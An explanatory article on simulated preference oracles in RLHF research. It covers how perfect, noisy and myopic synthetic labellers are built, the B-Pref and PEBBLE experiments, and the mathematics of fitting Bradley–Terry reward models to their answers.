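# Simulated human preference oracles in RLHF research: perfect, noisy and myopic feedback models

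## What is a simulated preference oracle, and why use one instead of people?

A simulated preference oracle is a computer program that stands in for a human judge in research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Given two short clips of an agent's behaviour, the program picks the better one using a reward function that the researcher knows and the agent never sees. It is also called a simulated teacher, scripted teacher or synthetic labeller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "oracle" for whoever or whatever answers the queries, including people, while experimental papers mostly reserve the word for the program.

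Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, observe that most work in the field develops and compares methods using synthetic labellers, usually ones that never err, and that tests with people tend to be cursory. Researchers use synthetic labellers partly to save money and time, and partly because of how RLHF works.

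### The RLHF loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) so as to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version of it will often produce behaviour that scores well and satisfies nobody. RLHF replaces the handwritten function with one learned from comparisons, in a loop:

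1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the software stores what happened.
2. The software cuts segments out of the stored behaviour and selects pairs of them. A segment is a sequence of states and actions of some fixed length H.
3. A judge compares the two segments in each pair and picks the better one, or declares a tie, or declines to answer.
4. The software fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to all the answers so far.
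5. The agent trains on the output of the reward model as though it were the reward, and the loop starts again.

Segments are short. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, used segments of 25 or 50 timesteps. In step 2, many methods train several reward models and ask about the pairs for which the models' predictions differ most.

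Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training matters because a better agent gets into situations that the early clips never covered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the agent in the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same volley over and over.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison gives one small piece of information about a whole clip, while the agent needs a number at every step. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It works on returns, where the return of a segment or an episode is the sum of the rewards in it. The chance of preferring segment A to segment B is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their returns:

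P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here R(A) is the sum of the reward model's outputs over segment A. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the judge's actual answers more probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single pair is

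loss = −[y · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred to A)]

with y equal to 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B, and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the reward model currently assigns 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 to the three steps of segment A, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the three steps of segment B. The returns are 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the judge chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training pushes the two returns a little further apart. If the judge chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the returns in the opposite direction with a gradient 2.7 times as large. Unexpected answers therefore change the model more than expected ones, and the loss does not distinguish an answer that is merely unexpected from one that is mistaken.

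The label does not show which of the three steps led to A's win, which can only be inferred by fitting many pairs. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change the label if the two segments are equally long, so comparisons between such segments cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Christiano and colleagues set the average output of their reward model to zero.

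### Hiding a known reward

A person who compares clips presumably applies some standard, but researchers can't observe it as a number for each timestep, which makes failures hard to diagnose. If an agent trained on a person's answers behaves oddly, the answers may have been poor, the reward model may have fitted them badly, or the agent may have failed to optimise a good reward model. Success is also hard to measure. When Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, they had no score to report, so they shared videos instead.

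To use an oracle, the researcher takes a task that already has a reward function, such as an Atari game with its score, and hides that function, called the ground-truth reward, from the agent. The oracle adds up the reward over each segment and bases its answers on the totals. The agent learns only from those answers, and the researcher then scores it on the ground-truth reward. Christiano and colleagues define preferences as "generated by" a reward function if the segment with the higher total reward is always preferred. An agent that has learned well from such preferences should earn a high total of that same reward. A perfect oracle's preferences meet this definition by construction, so if the agent does badly, the researcher can rule out bad labels as the cause.

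A known reward also allows more detailed checks. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the ground-truth reward at each step of an episode and found the two reasonably well aligned. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) simulates experts who answer reliably, at random or in reverse, so the researchers know which experts are reliable as well as which clips are better. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses the hidden reward only to make the dataset, and the agent has no access to it during or after training.

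Even when the reward is hidden, the length of an episode can reveal information about the goal, because many simulated tasks end the episode when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. The open-source library imitation, made for this kind of research, stops with an error by default if it detects episodes of different lengths.

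### Cost, speed and repeatability

Human labels are affordable for a single training run. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who averaged three to five seconds per query, and a run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

Research, however, needs many runs. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms with six simulated teachers on four tasks, ten times each, for a total of 480 runs. Assuming 1,000 queries per run and four seconds per query, people would have needed more than 500 hours of continuous judging, and as much again after any change to the algorithms. The runs could not have shared one set of labels, because each agent produces different behaviour for people to compare. Metcalf and colleagues did collect human labels on a large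 scale. In each of ten rounds, they had 50 people judge each of 200 pairs, which made about 100,000 judgements per task, to test one learning method.

An oracle answers at once and costs almost nothing, so researchers can easily repeat their experiments. Repetition is important because reinforcement learning gives quite different results from one random start to the next. In the robotics experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each curve for synthetic labels averages five runs, while each curve for human labels shows one. Progress on one task was irregular because a contractor had strayed from the usual labelling schedule. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), a study of agents that learn from human ratings, gives a related reason to use a synthetic oracle, which is that chance alone can produce a misleading result when there are only a few human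 participants.

Simulated oracles now also save time and money when they stand in for AI judges instead of people. *SPEAR* (2026) trains robot arms on the preferences of vision-language models, which are slow and expensive to run. For its ablations (experiments that remove or swap one component at a time), it replaces these models with an oracle that abstains, answers correctly or flips the answer, with probabilities calibrated to five open models.

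### Normalised return

Raw returns mean little across tasks, since one task may pay out hundreds of points and another a handful. Lee and colleagues therefore report the normalised return:

normalised return = average return of the agent trained on preferences / average return of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward

Both returns are totals of ground-truth reward. If the first agent earns 720 and the second 900, the normalised return is 0.8. Dividing by the second agent's return accounts for the difficulty of the task, so the ratio shows how much reward the first agent loses by learning from comparisons. On a hard task where direct training reaches only 300 out of a possible 1,000, an agent that earns 290 has lost almost nothing by learning from preferences.

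The ratio can exceed 1. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robotics agents of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better than agents that received the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gives early credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. However, the ratio makes sense only for positive returns. In the small grid world used in *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Makarov, 2024), every reward is zero or a negative distance to the goal. An agent with a return of −30 would have a ratio of 1.5 against a baseline of −20, despite doing worse.

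Definitions also differ between papers. Metcalf and colleagues average the ratio over all of training, so a slow start lowers the figure. Lee and colleagues use the task success rate for their robot-arm tasks.

### SimTeacher: one program with five settings

The oracle in most early experiments was perfect. Lee and colleagues thought this unrealistic, given how many ways people have of going wrong, and wrote a more general program called SimTeacher. For each pair it first adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment. If even the better segment falls short of a skip threshold, the program returns no label, much as a person might decline to choose between two clips that show nothing of the desired behaviour. If the two returns differ by less than an equal threshold, it returns a tie. Otherwise it draws an answer from a Bradley–Terry model with two additions:

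P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · [G(B) − G(A)])), where G = Σ γ^(H−t) · r(t)

Here r(t) is the ground-truth reward at step t of a segment with H steps. The rationality coefficient β scales the difference between the segments. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity, the program always chooses the better segment. The discount factor γ sets the weight of earlier steps relative to later ones. Finally, the program reverses its answer with probability ε, called the flip rate.

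Lee and colleagues defined six teachers by filling in the five settings:

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Skip threshold | Equal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (perfect) | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc (noisy, Boltzmann) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake (noisy, flips) | ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Myopic (late-weighted) | ∞ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | ∞ | 1 | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Equal | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0 |

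Suppose the rewards in the earlier example are the true ones, so A's total reward is 2.0 and B's is 1.0. Oracle always picks A. Stoc picks A 73% of the time, and would do so more often if the gap were wider. Mistake picks A 90% of the time, whatever the gap. Myopic always picks A because A leads at every step. It goes wrong only when one segment does better in the late steps but the other has the higher total.

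"Myopic" here means that later steps count more. The last step of the segment has a weight of 1 and the weights shrink towards the start, so the first step of a 50-step segment counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. The synthetic oracle in the imitation library also has a discount setting, but it uses ordinary discounting, which gives earlier steps more weight.

The two thresholds need different values on different tasks because the rewards have different scales. Lee and colleagues set them to a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over the length of a segment, so they rise as the agent improves.

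The oracle uses the Bradley–Terry formula to produce answers, and the learner uses it to interpret them. In B-Pref the learner always fits the plain version, without β or γ, and gets no information about which teacher produced the answers. The experiments therefore test what happens when the learner's assumptions about the teacher are wrong.

Each of the other five teachers differs from Oracle in a single setting, so differences in results can be traced to that setting. If an algorithm reaches a normalised return of 0.9 with Oracle and 0.6 with Mistake, the flipped labels must account for the drop, apart from random variation between runs, which ten repetitions help to average out. If Mistake were also short-sighted, the comparison couldn't show how much of the drop each fault caused. Unexpectedly, on a hard four-legged walking task, Skip and Equal helped the learner more than perfect labels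 did.

Changing one setting at a time doesn't show how faults combine. A tired person may be careless and also fixated on the end of the clip, and those faults might compound. Lee and colleagues note that users of the benchmark can build teachers that combine faults, but their own experiments do not include any. The faults also aren't matched in severity. How often Stoc errs depends on the scale of the task's rewards, while Mistake errs on a tenth of all pairs in every task, so comparing the two provides little evidence about which kind of error is worse in general.

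### What the author leaves out

The main limit of any oracle is that it contains only the human failings its author wrote into it. Lee and colleagues concede that perhaps none of their simulated teachers matches real human behaviour exactly. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list much that synthetic feedback misses: fatigue, distraction, delay, misunderstanding of the task, and disagreement between labellers. Some labellers also "straightline", giving the same response repeatedly to get through the work.

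The Equal teacher marks two similar clips as a tie, which assumes that the judge notices the similarity. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) points out that a non-expert may not notice it, or may overlook a small detail that determines which clip is better, such as a ball that is barely visible in the frame.

The oracle can also have too much information. Standard simulated-robot tasks penalise large joint torques, which people can't see in a video. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed those penalties from the reward, so that the oracle's feedback would not depend on information unavailable to a human judge.

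Tests with a simulated oracle can also be circular. If the oracle draws its answers from the same model that the learner assumes, learning from it is likely to be easier than learning from people. Christiano and colleagues noted that a 2012 method by Wilson and colleagues had learned from synthetic feedback drawn from its own Bayesian model, and that it was unclear whether the method could work with real feedback.

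*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a perfect oracle for all its main experiments. In a side test on crowd-sourced labels, none of the methods fitted the answers well. The suspected cause is that the labels came from many people with different preferences, whereas the oracle answered from a single reward function.

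## What does a perfect oracle test, and what does it hide?

A perfect oracle always prefers the segment with the higher ground-truth return, however small the difference. For example, it picks a segment in which a robot earns a return of 40 over one with a return of 39.9 just as reliably as over one with a return of 12.

Researchers have handled exact ties in return differently. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues' perfect teacher picks the second segment unless the first has a strictly higher return, so ties go to the second. The oracle that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games declared indifference instead. Ties were fairly common there because points are rare in some games, and both segments could easily contain none. Christiano and colleagues say that ties still give the reward model significant information, provided they are not too common.

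### Finding the cause of a shortfall

If an agent trained on perfect labels earns less than one trained on the ground-truth reward, the most likely causes are the choice of pairs, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. If both agents use the same reinforcement learning algorithm, most of that algorithm's weaknesses cancel out of the comparison, but some still affect it because the learned reward keeps changing during training while the ground-truth reward stays fixed.

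Researchers can narrow down the cause of poor performance by changing one part of the system while keeping the labels perfect. Christiano and colleagues did this with 700 labels per run on robotics tasks and 5,500 on Atari games. Their method normally selects pairs of segments for which several reward models give differing predictions, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. Shortening the segments to a single timestep made the robotics agents perform considerably worse, and they would have needed many more comparisons to make up the difference.

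Exploration was difficult in the driving game Enduro because an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car. Agents trained on the real score therefore learned slowly. Agents trained on synthetic labels had the same difficulty, and better labels of the same kind would not have helped.

### The early results

Christiano and colleagues tested synthetic labels on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. On the robotics tasks, they tried 350, 700 and 1,400 labels. With 700, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. A quarter of the labels were for behaviour from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell steadily, to half its initial value after two million timesteps.

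Atari was harder. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen, since a reward model could otherwise have read the reward directly. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to training on the real score. In Seaquest and Qbert the agents got near that level but took longer. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never reached it, though they often cleared the first level of SpaceInvaders. (The paper also lists the Atari label counts as 350, 700 and 1,400, which does not fit the 3,300 and 5,500 it mentions elsewhere and is probably a slip.)

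Four years later, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used the same kind of oracle to test an algorithm that needs fewer labels. PEBBLE makes two main changes. Before asking any questions, the agent spends 10,000 timesteps exploring without task reward, seeking states unlike those it has visited, so that the first clips show a range of behaviour instead of random twitching. The agent also learns from all its stored experience, which the software relabels each time the reward model changes because the old rewards are out of date.

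PEBBLE builds on a reinforcement learning algorithm called SAC. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels matched SAC trained with the ground-truth reward. Even with 2,100 labels, a reimplementation of the older method using the PPO algorithm fell short of PPO trained with the ground-truth reward. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, relabelling greatly improved performance, and the initial exploration improved it further. The oracle never erred, so neither improvement can have come from handling wrong labels better.

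PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, but it needed more labels. The label budgets ran from 2,500 to 10,000 on four of the tasks and up to 50,000 on the other two, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 56 hours to supply 50,000 labels for a single run. A perfect oracle makes such experiments possible, and the results establish that the comparisons contain enough information to learn the task, but collecting that many labels from a person would be impractical.

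A perfect oracle also passes on any flaw in the reward it uses. In the same study, an agent trained on the standard reward for the Walker task got the maximum score while walking on one leg. An agent that learned the same gait from a perfect oracle would have a normalised return of about 1. An agent trained with 200 answers from the researchers learned to walk on both legs.

### Which pairs to ask about, and when

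Perfect labels are useful for comparing ways of choosing queries, because the labels differ only in which pairs they cover. The simplest method, uniform sampling, picks pairs at random. Uncertainty sampling draws a large batch and keeps the pairs for which the current reward model's predictions are least certain, either because several copies of the model disagree or because one copy gives each segment close to a 50% chance of being preferred. In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, but made no difference on the easier Walker and Cheetah tasks and little on the easier robot-arm tasks.

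B-Pref extended the comparison to six methods on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs each. Lee and colleagues added coverage sampling, which picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, and two hybrids that filter by uncertainty and then by coverage. The two methods that used only uncertainty did best. Coverage sampling did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

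Another experiment used the perfect oracle to test the timing of queries. It compared three schedules with the same total number of queries. A uniform schedule has the same number in every session, a decaying schedule starts with twice as many and tapers off, and an increasing schedule starts with half as many and builds up. On most tasks, neither alternative improved much on the uniform schedule. An algorithm seems to need fresh labels as the agent improves, but their exact timing seems to matter little.

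Later work uses more elaborate selection rules. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes each pair of trajectories by the difference between their features, the quantities that the reward depends on. Its algorithm gathers a batch of pairs and requests labels only for those whose differences point in directions that earlier queries have covered poorly. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, with labels generated from the built-in reward, this version performed best of the three tested and used far fewer queries.

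Counting oracle labels is still a common way to measure progress. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, which reduces the number of oracle labels by having a vision-language model label most pairs. The model scores how well the images match a description of the task. ROVED then checks each label against the reward model's prediction. It accepts the label if the two agree well enough and reverses it if the reward model gives that label a probability below 0.001. The remaining pairs are candidates for the oracle. The paper does not specify how the oracle in its main tests answers, but the set-up follows PEBBLE's, so the oracle presumably uses the ground-truth reward.

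ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels on most of eight Meta-World tasks. It needed 63.5% fewer labels for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for the sweeping task and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When Ghosh and colleagues started from a vision-language model already adapted to a related task, 2,500 labels worked as well as 25,000.

These savings may not carry over fully to other judges. ROVED and uncertainty sampling both send the oracle the pairs that are difficult for the software. A perfect oracle answers these as accurately as easy pairs, but a person might not. Lee and colleagues found that their Equal teacher, which declares a tie when two returns are close, declared more ties under uncertainty sampling than under the other methods. The uncertain pairs therefore have closer returns on average, and experiments with a perfect oracle probably overstate the value of asking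 about them.

### Order without distance

Even a perfect oracle reveals only which of two returns is higher, not by how much. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 10, 6 and 0, and the oracle compares them two at a time. A reward model that assigns them 10, 3 and 0 agrees with every answer, so more comparisons of the same outcomes would not reveal the error.

The mistake matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action always leads to the middle outcome, and another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. The gamble is worth 5 on average under either reward. The safe action is worth 6 under the true reward but only 3 under the learned reward, so the agent wrongly prefers to gamble.

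Adding up rewards over time can cause the same problem without any randomness. Two visits to the middle outcome earn 12, more than the 10 from one visit to the best outcome and one to the worst, but the reward model gives totals of 6 and 10. Here, however, comparing these two-step segments directly can help, because the oracle will prefer the first and the reward model will have to raise its value for the middle outcome. How much can be learned from the order of returns therefore depends on which segments the environment can produce.

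In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out in general which reward functions would remain consistent with error-free answers if the learner had unlimited data, including comparisons between segments of different lengths. In the most favourable environments, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition up to a positive scale factor, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In the least favourable ones, they determine only the order of the individual rewards and which of them are zero.

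Skalse and colleagues find that most of the other data sources they study, such as demonstrations by an expert who makes a certain kind of random error, leave some ambiguity about the reward but still determine an optimal policy. They find that error-free comparisons do not, because order alone is not enough in environments with chance. An oracle that errs more often on close pairs provides more information, since its error rates depend on the sizes of the gaps. Comparing gambles also helps. An oracle with access to the reward could easily compare a sure 6 with an even chance of 10 or 0, and unlimited comparisons like this would determine the reward closely enough to find the best policy.

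This theory describes what a learner could know given infinite data from the assumed process in a fixed environment. Its bearing on the benchmark results is less clear. The physics in simulated robotics tasks is close to deterministic, so the gambling problem should be mild. The adding-up problem could still arise, and it may partly explain why single-step segments did badly in two of the studies above. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer segments helped PEBBLE because they give more context for reward learning. Longer segments also directly constrain how rewards add up, which single-step comparisons do not, and they cover more states per label. Neither study separates these explanations.

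Comparisons don't show how much better one segment is than another, but one experiment suggests that this may not be a serious limitation. Christiano and colleagues built an oracle that reported each segment's actual total reward, and trained the reward model to predict that number. Although these totals contain strictly more information than comparisons, comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the totals varied widely in scale and were hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

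### Why the fitted gap keeps growing

If the answers do not determine the size of a gap, something else in the training has to. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes it in one direction only. Let d be the reward model's return for segment A minus its return for segment B, and suppose the oracle always prefers A. The loss for the pair and its slope are

loss = log(1 + exp(−d))

slope = −1 / (1 + exp(d))

The slope is negative for every value of d, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The loss is about 0.31 at d = 1, 0.007 at d = 5, and 0.00005 at d = 10. The loss approaches zero as d grows but never reaches it.

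The same happens with any number of pairs, as long as some reward function ranks them all correctly. If that function is multiplied by a constant c, every gap, being positive, grows in proportion to c. Every term of the loss therefore shrinks towards zero as c increases, and no finite reward function minimises the total. Statisticians call such data separable. Labels from a perfect oracle are always separable if there are no exact ties, because the ground-truth reward ranks every pair correctly. The reward model only needs to be flexible enough to represent a function that does the same.

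In practice, training stops while the gap is still finite. The slope shrinks quickly as the gap grows, to about 1/22,000 at a gap of 10, so under plain gradient descent on a single pair the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Researchers also add safeguards. The table shows where the gap for a single pair would settle under each of several training rules if training ran to the end.

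| Training rule for a pair in which A always wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry loss | no limit |
| Penalty of 0.001 · d² added to the loss | 4.7 |
| Penalty of 0.01 · d² added to the loss | 2.8 |
| Target of 95% for A instead of 100% | 2.9 |
| Reward limited to between −1 and 1 per step, 50 steps | approaches 100 |

None of these values depends on the true returns. With the stronger penalty, the fitted gap is 2.8 whether the true gap is 0.01 or 30. A real reward model is partly protected from this because one network has to fit many overlapping pairs at once, and a step that appears in several segments must have the same reward in each. The overall scale still comes from the safeguard rather than the oracle.

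Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights in the network, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption alone does not stop the growth, because the predicted chance of A still rises towards 95% as the gap widens. PEBBLE and B-Pref limit the reward at each step by passing the network's output through a tanh function, but this limit is loose for long segments. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues capped the size of the reward parameters.

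The guarantee they prove on how much reward the agent loses while learning weakens as the largest allowed gap grows. It contains the square root of a quantity that grows roughly exponentially with that gap, so a gap of 10 gives a factor of about 150. The guarantee weakens because, when a large gap makes one answer almost certain, observing that answer reveals very little about the gap's exact size. This is a worst case, and agents may do much better.

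An inflated scale is often harmless for a robot, because it does not change which policy is best, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a fixed spread anyway. It can matter when the training objective weighs the reward against something else. Language models are the main example. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting away from its starting point, and the best policy under such a penalty satisfies

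P(A) / P(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B) · exp(d / τ)

where P₀ is the starting model's probability and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal chances and τ is 10. A gap of 10 leaves B with a 27% chance, while a gap of 100 leaves it with less than one in 20,000. As d goes to infinity, B disappears no matter how strong the penalty is.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace problems of this kind to an approximation in standard RLHF, which uses a score for each option in place of preferences between pairs. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, makes the same approximation. It may be more exposed to score gaps that grow without limit, since a separate reward model that fits the labels imperfectly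 tends to keep the gaps finite.

### Skipped pairs and ties

B-Pref's Skip and Equal teachers, which replace some of Oracle's perfect answers with no answer or a tie, did better than Oracle on Quadruped. This suggests that perfect answers are not always the best feedback. Lee and colleagues present the result in charts and do not explain it.

Both teachers use the same threshold, which rises with the agent's performance. If the agent earns 300 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it averages 15 per 50-step segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that. Skip then gives no answer if both segments earn less than 1.5, and Equal declares a tie if their returns differ by less than 1.5. (The B-Pref paper describes Skip at one point as dropping pairs with similar behaviour, but its algorithm drops pairs in which both segments do badly.)

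For Equal, a plausible explanation is that ties supply some of the missing information about distance, because each label now shows whether the gap is below the threshold. Ties also stop the fitted gaps from growing without limit. Suppose two pairs have true gaps of 4 and 0.5, and the reward model can only learn some multiple c of the true reward. Under a perfect oracle both pairs have a clear winner, so the loss keeps falling as c grows. Equal labels the second pair a tie, which penalises any gap between its two segments, so the loss is lowest when c is about 1.03. The exact number depends on the threshold and the mix of pairs, but it is finite.

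This cannot explain the success of Skip, which never declares a tie. Skip removes comparisons between two failures. If a robot falls over in both clips, one clip may still earn 0.3 and the other 0.2, and a perfect oracle will prefer the first. The loss gives that answer the same weight as a choice between walking and falling, so much of the reward model's training may go towards fitting differences that have little to do with walking. As the algorithm is written, skipped queries still count towards the number asked in a session, so Skip's agents seem to have learned more from fewer labels.

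The way B-Pref selects pairs could strengthen both effects. It compared teachers using disagreement sampling, which tends to pick close pairs, where a perfect oracle's confident answers are least informative about what matters. But uncertainty sampling also produced the highest returns with the Equal teacher, even though it led to more ties and so fewer clear preferences. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the information in uncertain queries.

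The evidence for this is thin. The advantage over Oracle stood out on only one of four tasks, with ten runs per teacher, and the researchers tried only one threshold. Varying the threshold would be a simple way to test whether ties help by conveying distance. If they do, a moderate threshold should work best, because Equal becomes the perfect oracle at a very low threshold and labels every pair a tie at a very high one. For Skip, one could remove the same number of pairs at random and see whether the advantage disappears.

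## How are noisy oracles built, and what does each kind of noise teach the learner?

A noisy oracle uses the same ground-truth reward as a perfect one, but it sometimes prefers the worse segment. Researchers add the errors in two standard ways. A flip oracle works out the correct answer and then reverses it with a fixed probability ε. A Boltzmann oracle draws its answer from the Bradley–Terry model, so its accuracy depends on how far apart the two segments are:

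flip oracle: P(correct) = 1 − ε

Boltzmann oracle: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · gap))

Here the gap is the better segment's ground-truth return minus the worse segment's. B-Pref's Mistake teacher is a flip oracle with ε = 0.1, and its Stoc teacher is a Boltzmann oracle with β = 1.

The designs reflect different ideas about why judges err. A flip oracle models someone who occasionally presses the wrong button, so it is as likely to prefer a fallen robot to a walking one as to misrank two similar walks. A Boltzmann oracle models someone who finds close comparisons hard but almost never errs on obvious ones.

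B-Pref's program can also combine the two kinds of error. The chance of a correct answer is then ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−β · gap)). With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the chance is 68% for a gap of 1 and approaches 90% as the gap widens.

### Flips and random answers

A judge who answers at random 10% of the time is wrong 5% of the time, because half of the random answers are correct by luck. A 10% flip rate therefore produces twice as many errors as a 10% chance of answering at random. A judge who always answers at random provides no information, and a flip oracle is equally uninformative at a flip rate of ε = 0.5. At ε = 1, the flip oracle reverses every answer, which would be as useful as perfect labels to a learner that knew about the reversal.

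Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer in the learner's model of the judge, not in the oracle. They included it because people have some constant chance of error that does not shrink to zero on very unequal pairs, as it does in the plain Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model scores A above B by 10 and the judge picks B, the plain model gives a loss of about 10 with a slope close to 1, the steepest possible. With the 10% assumption, the loss is about 3 and the slope is about 0.0008, so a mistaken answer has almost no effect on training. However, a correct answer also has almost no effect when the reward model is confidently wrong.

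The imitation library has a similar setting, `noise_prob`, in the learner's model of the judge. It is the assumed probability that the judge answers uniformly at random, and it defaults to zero. The library's synthetic judge, SyntheticGatherer, has no matching setting. It can produce Boltzmann errors but not errors at a constant rate, so a learner with `noise_prob` above zero allows for a kind of error that this judge doesn't make.

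### What the learner infers from one pair

Suppose the learner asks about the same two segments many times, and the oracle picks the better one in a fraction p of its answers. If d is the reward model's return for the better segment minus its return for the worse one, the average loss is

p · log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + exp(d))

This is lowest when the predicted chance of the better segment equals p, which happens at

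d = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a flip oracle, p is 1 − ε, so the fitted gap is ln((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.1 this is ln 9, or about 2.2, regardless of the size of the true gap. For a Boltzmann oracle, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the fitted gap is β times the true gap.

| True gap | Flip oracle (ε = 0.1): correct answers | Flip oracle: fitted gap | Boltzmann oracle (β = 1): correct answers | Boltzmann oracle: fitted gap |
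|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.2 | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 90% | 2.2 | 73% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.2 | 99.995% | 10 |

With perfect labels, the fitted reward gap for a pair grows without limit. Flipping some labels stops the growth, but the point where it stops depends only on the flip rate. The gap would be 2.9 at a flip rate of 5% and 1.4 at 20%.

Giving the learner the correct flip rate does not help it measure the gap. With ε set correctly to 0.1, the learner's model predicts at most 90% correct answers, and it reaches that figure only when the fitted gap is infinite, just as with a perfect oracle. If the learner uses the assumption of Christiano and colleagues, which amounts to 5% flips, and the true rate is 10%, the fitted gap is 2.8, which depends only on the two error rates.

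When two segments have close returns, flip labels identify the better one more efficiently than Boltzmann labels. The majority of five answers from a 10% flip oracle is right 99% of the time, however small the gap. A Boltzmann oracle with β = 1 would need about 2,300 answers to be as reliable when the gap is 0.1. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better grows in proportion to 1/(β · gap)². Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number, although mistakes also matter less when the gap is smaller.

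Researchers often collect only one label per pair, so the learner never sees these frequencies directly. In one experiment, for example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew each Bradley–Terry label once and kept it fixed throughout training, so a wrong label stayed wrong. The reward model can average out such errors only by fitting many pairs that resemble or overlap one another.

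### Three segments with no consistent scores

Flip oracles cause a further difficulty when pairs share segments. Suppose segment A is better than B, B is better than C, and the oracle flips 10% of its answers. To predict 90% for both A over B and B over C, the reward model has to score A about 2.2 above B and B about 2.2 above C. That puts A about 4.4 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. The oracle picks A over C only 90% of the time, so no set of scores can fit all three pairs.

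If the learner asks about each pair equally often, the best compromise has equal gaps between neighbours, by symmetry. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.8

where σ is the logistic function and d is the gap between neighbours. The solution is d ≈ 1.63. The model predicts 84% for A over B and for B over C, and 96% for A over C. It therefore underestimates the oracle's reliability on neighbours and overestimates it on the extremes.

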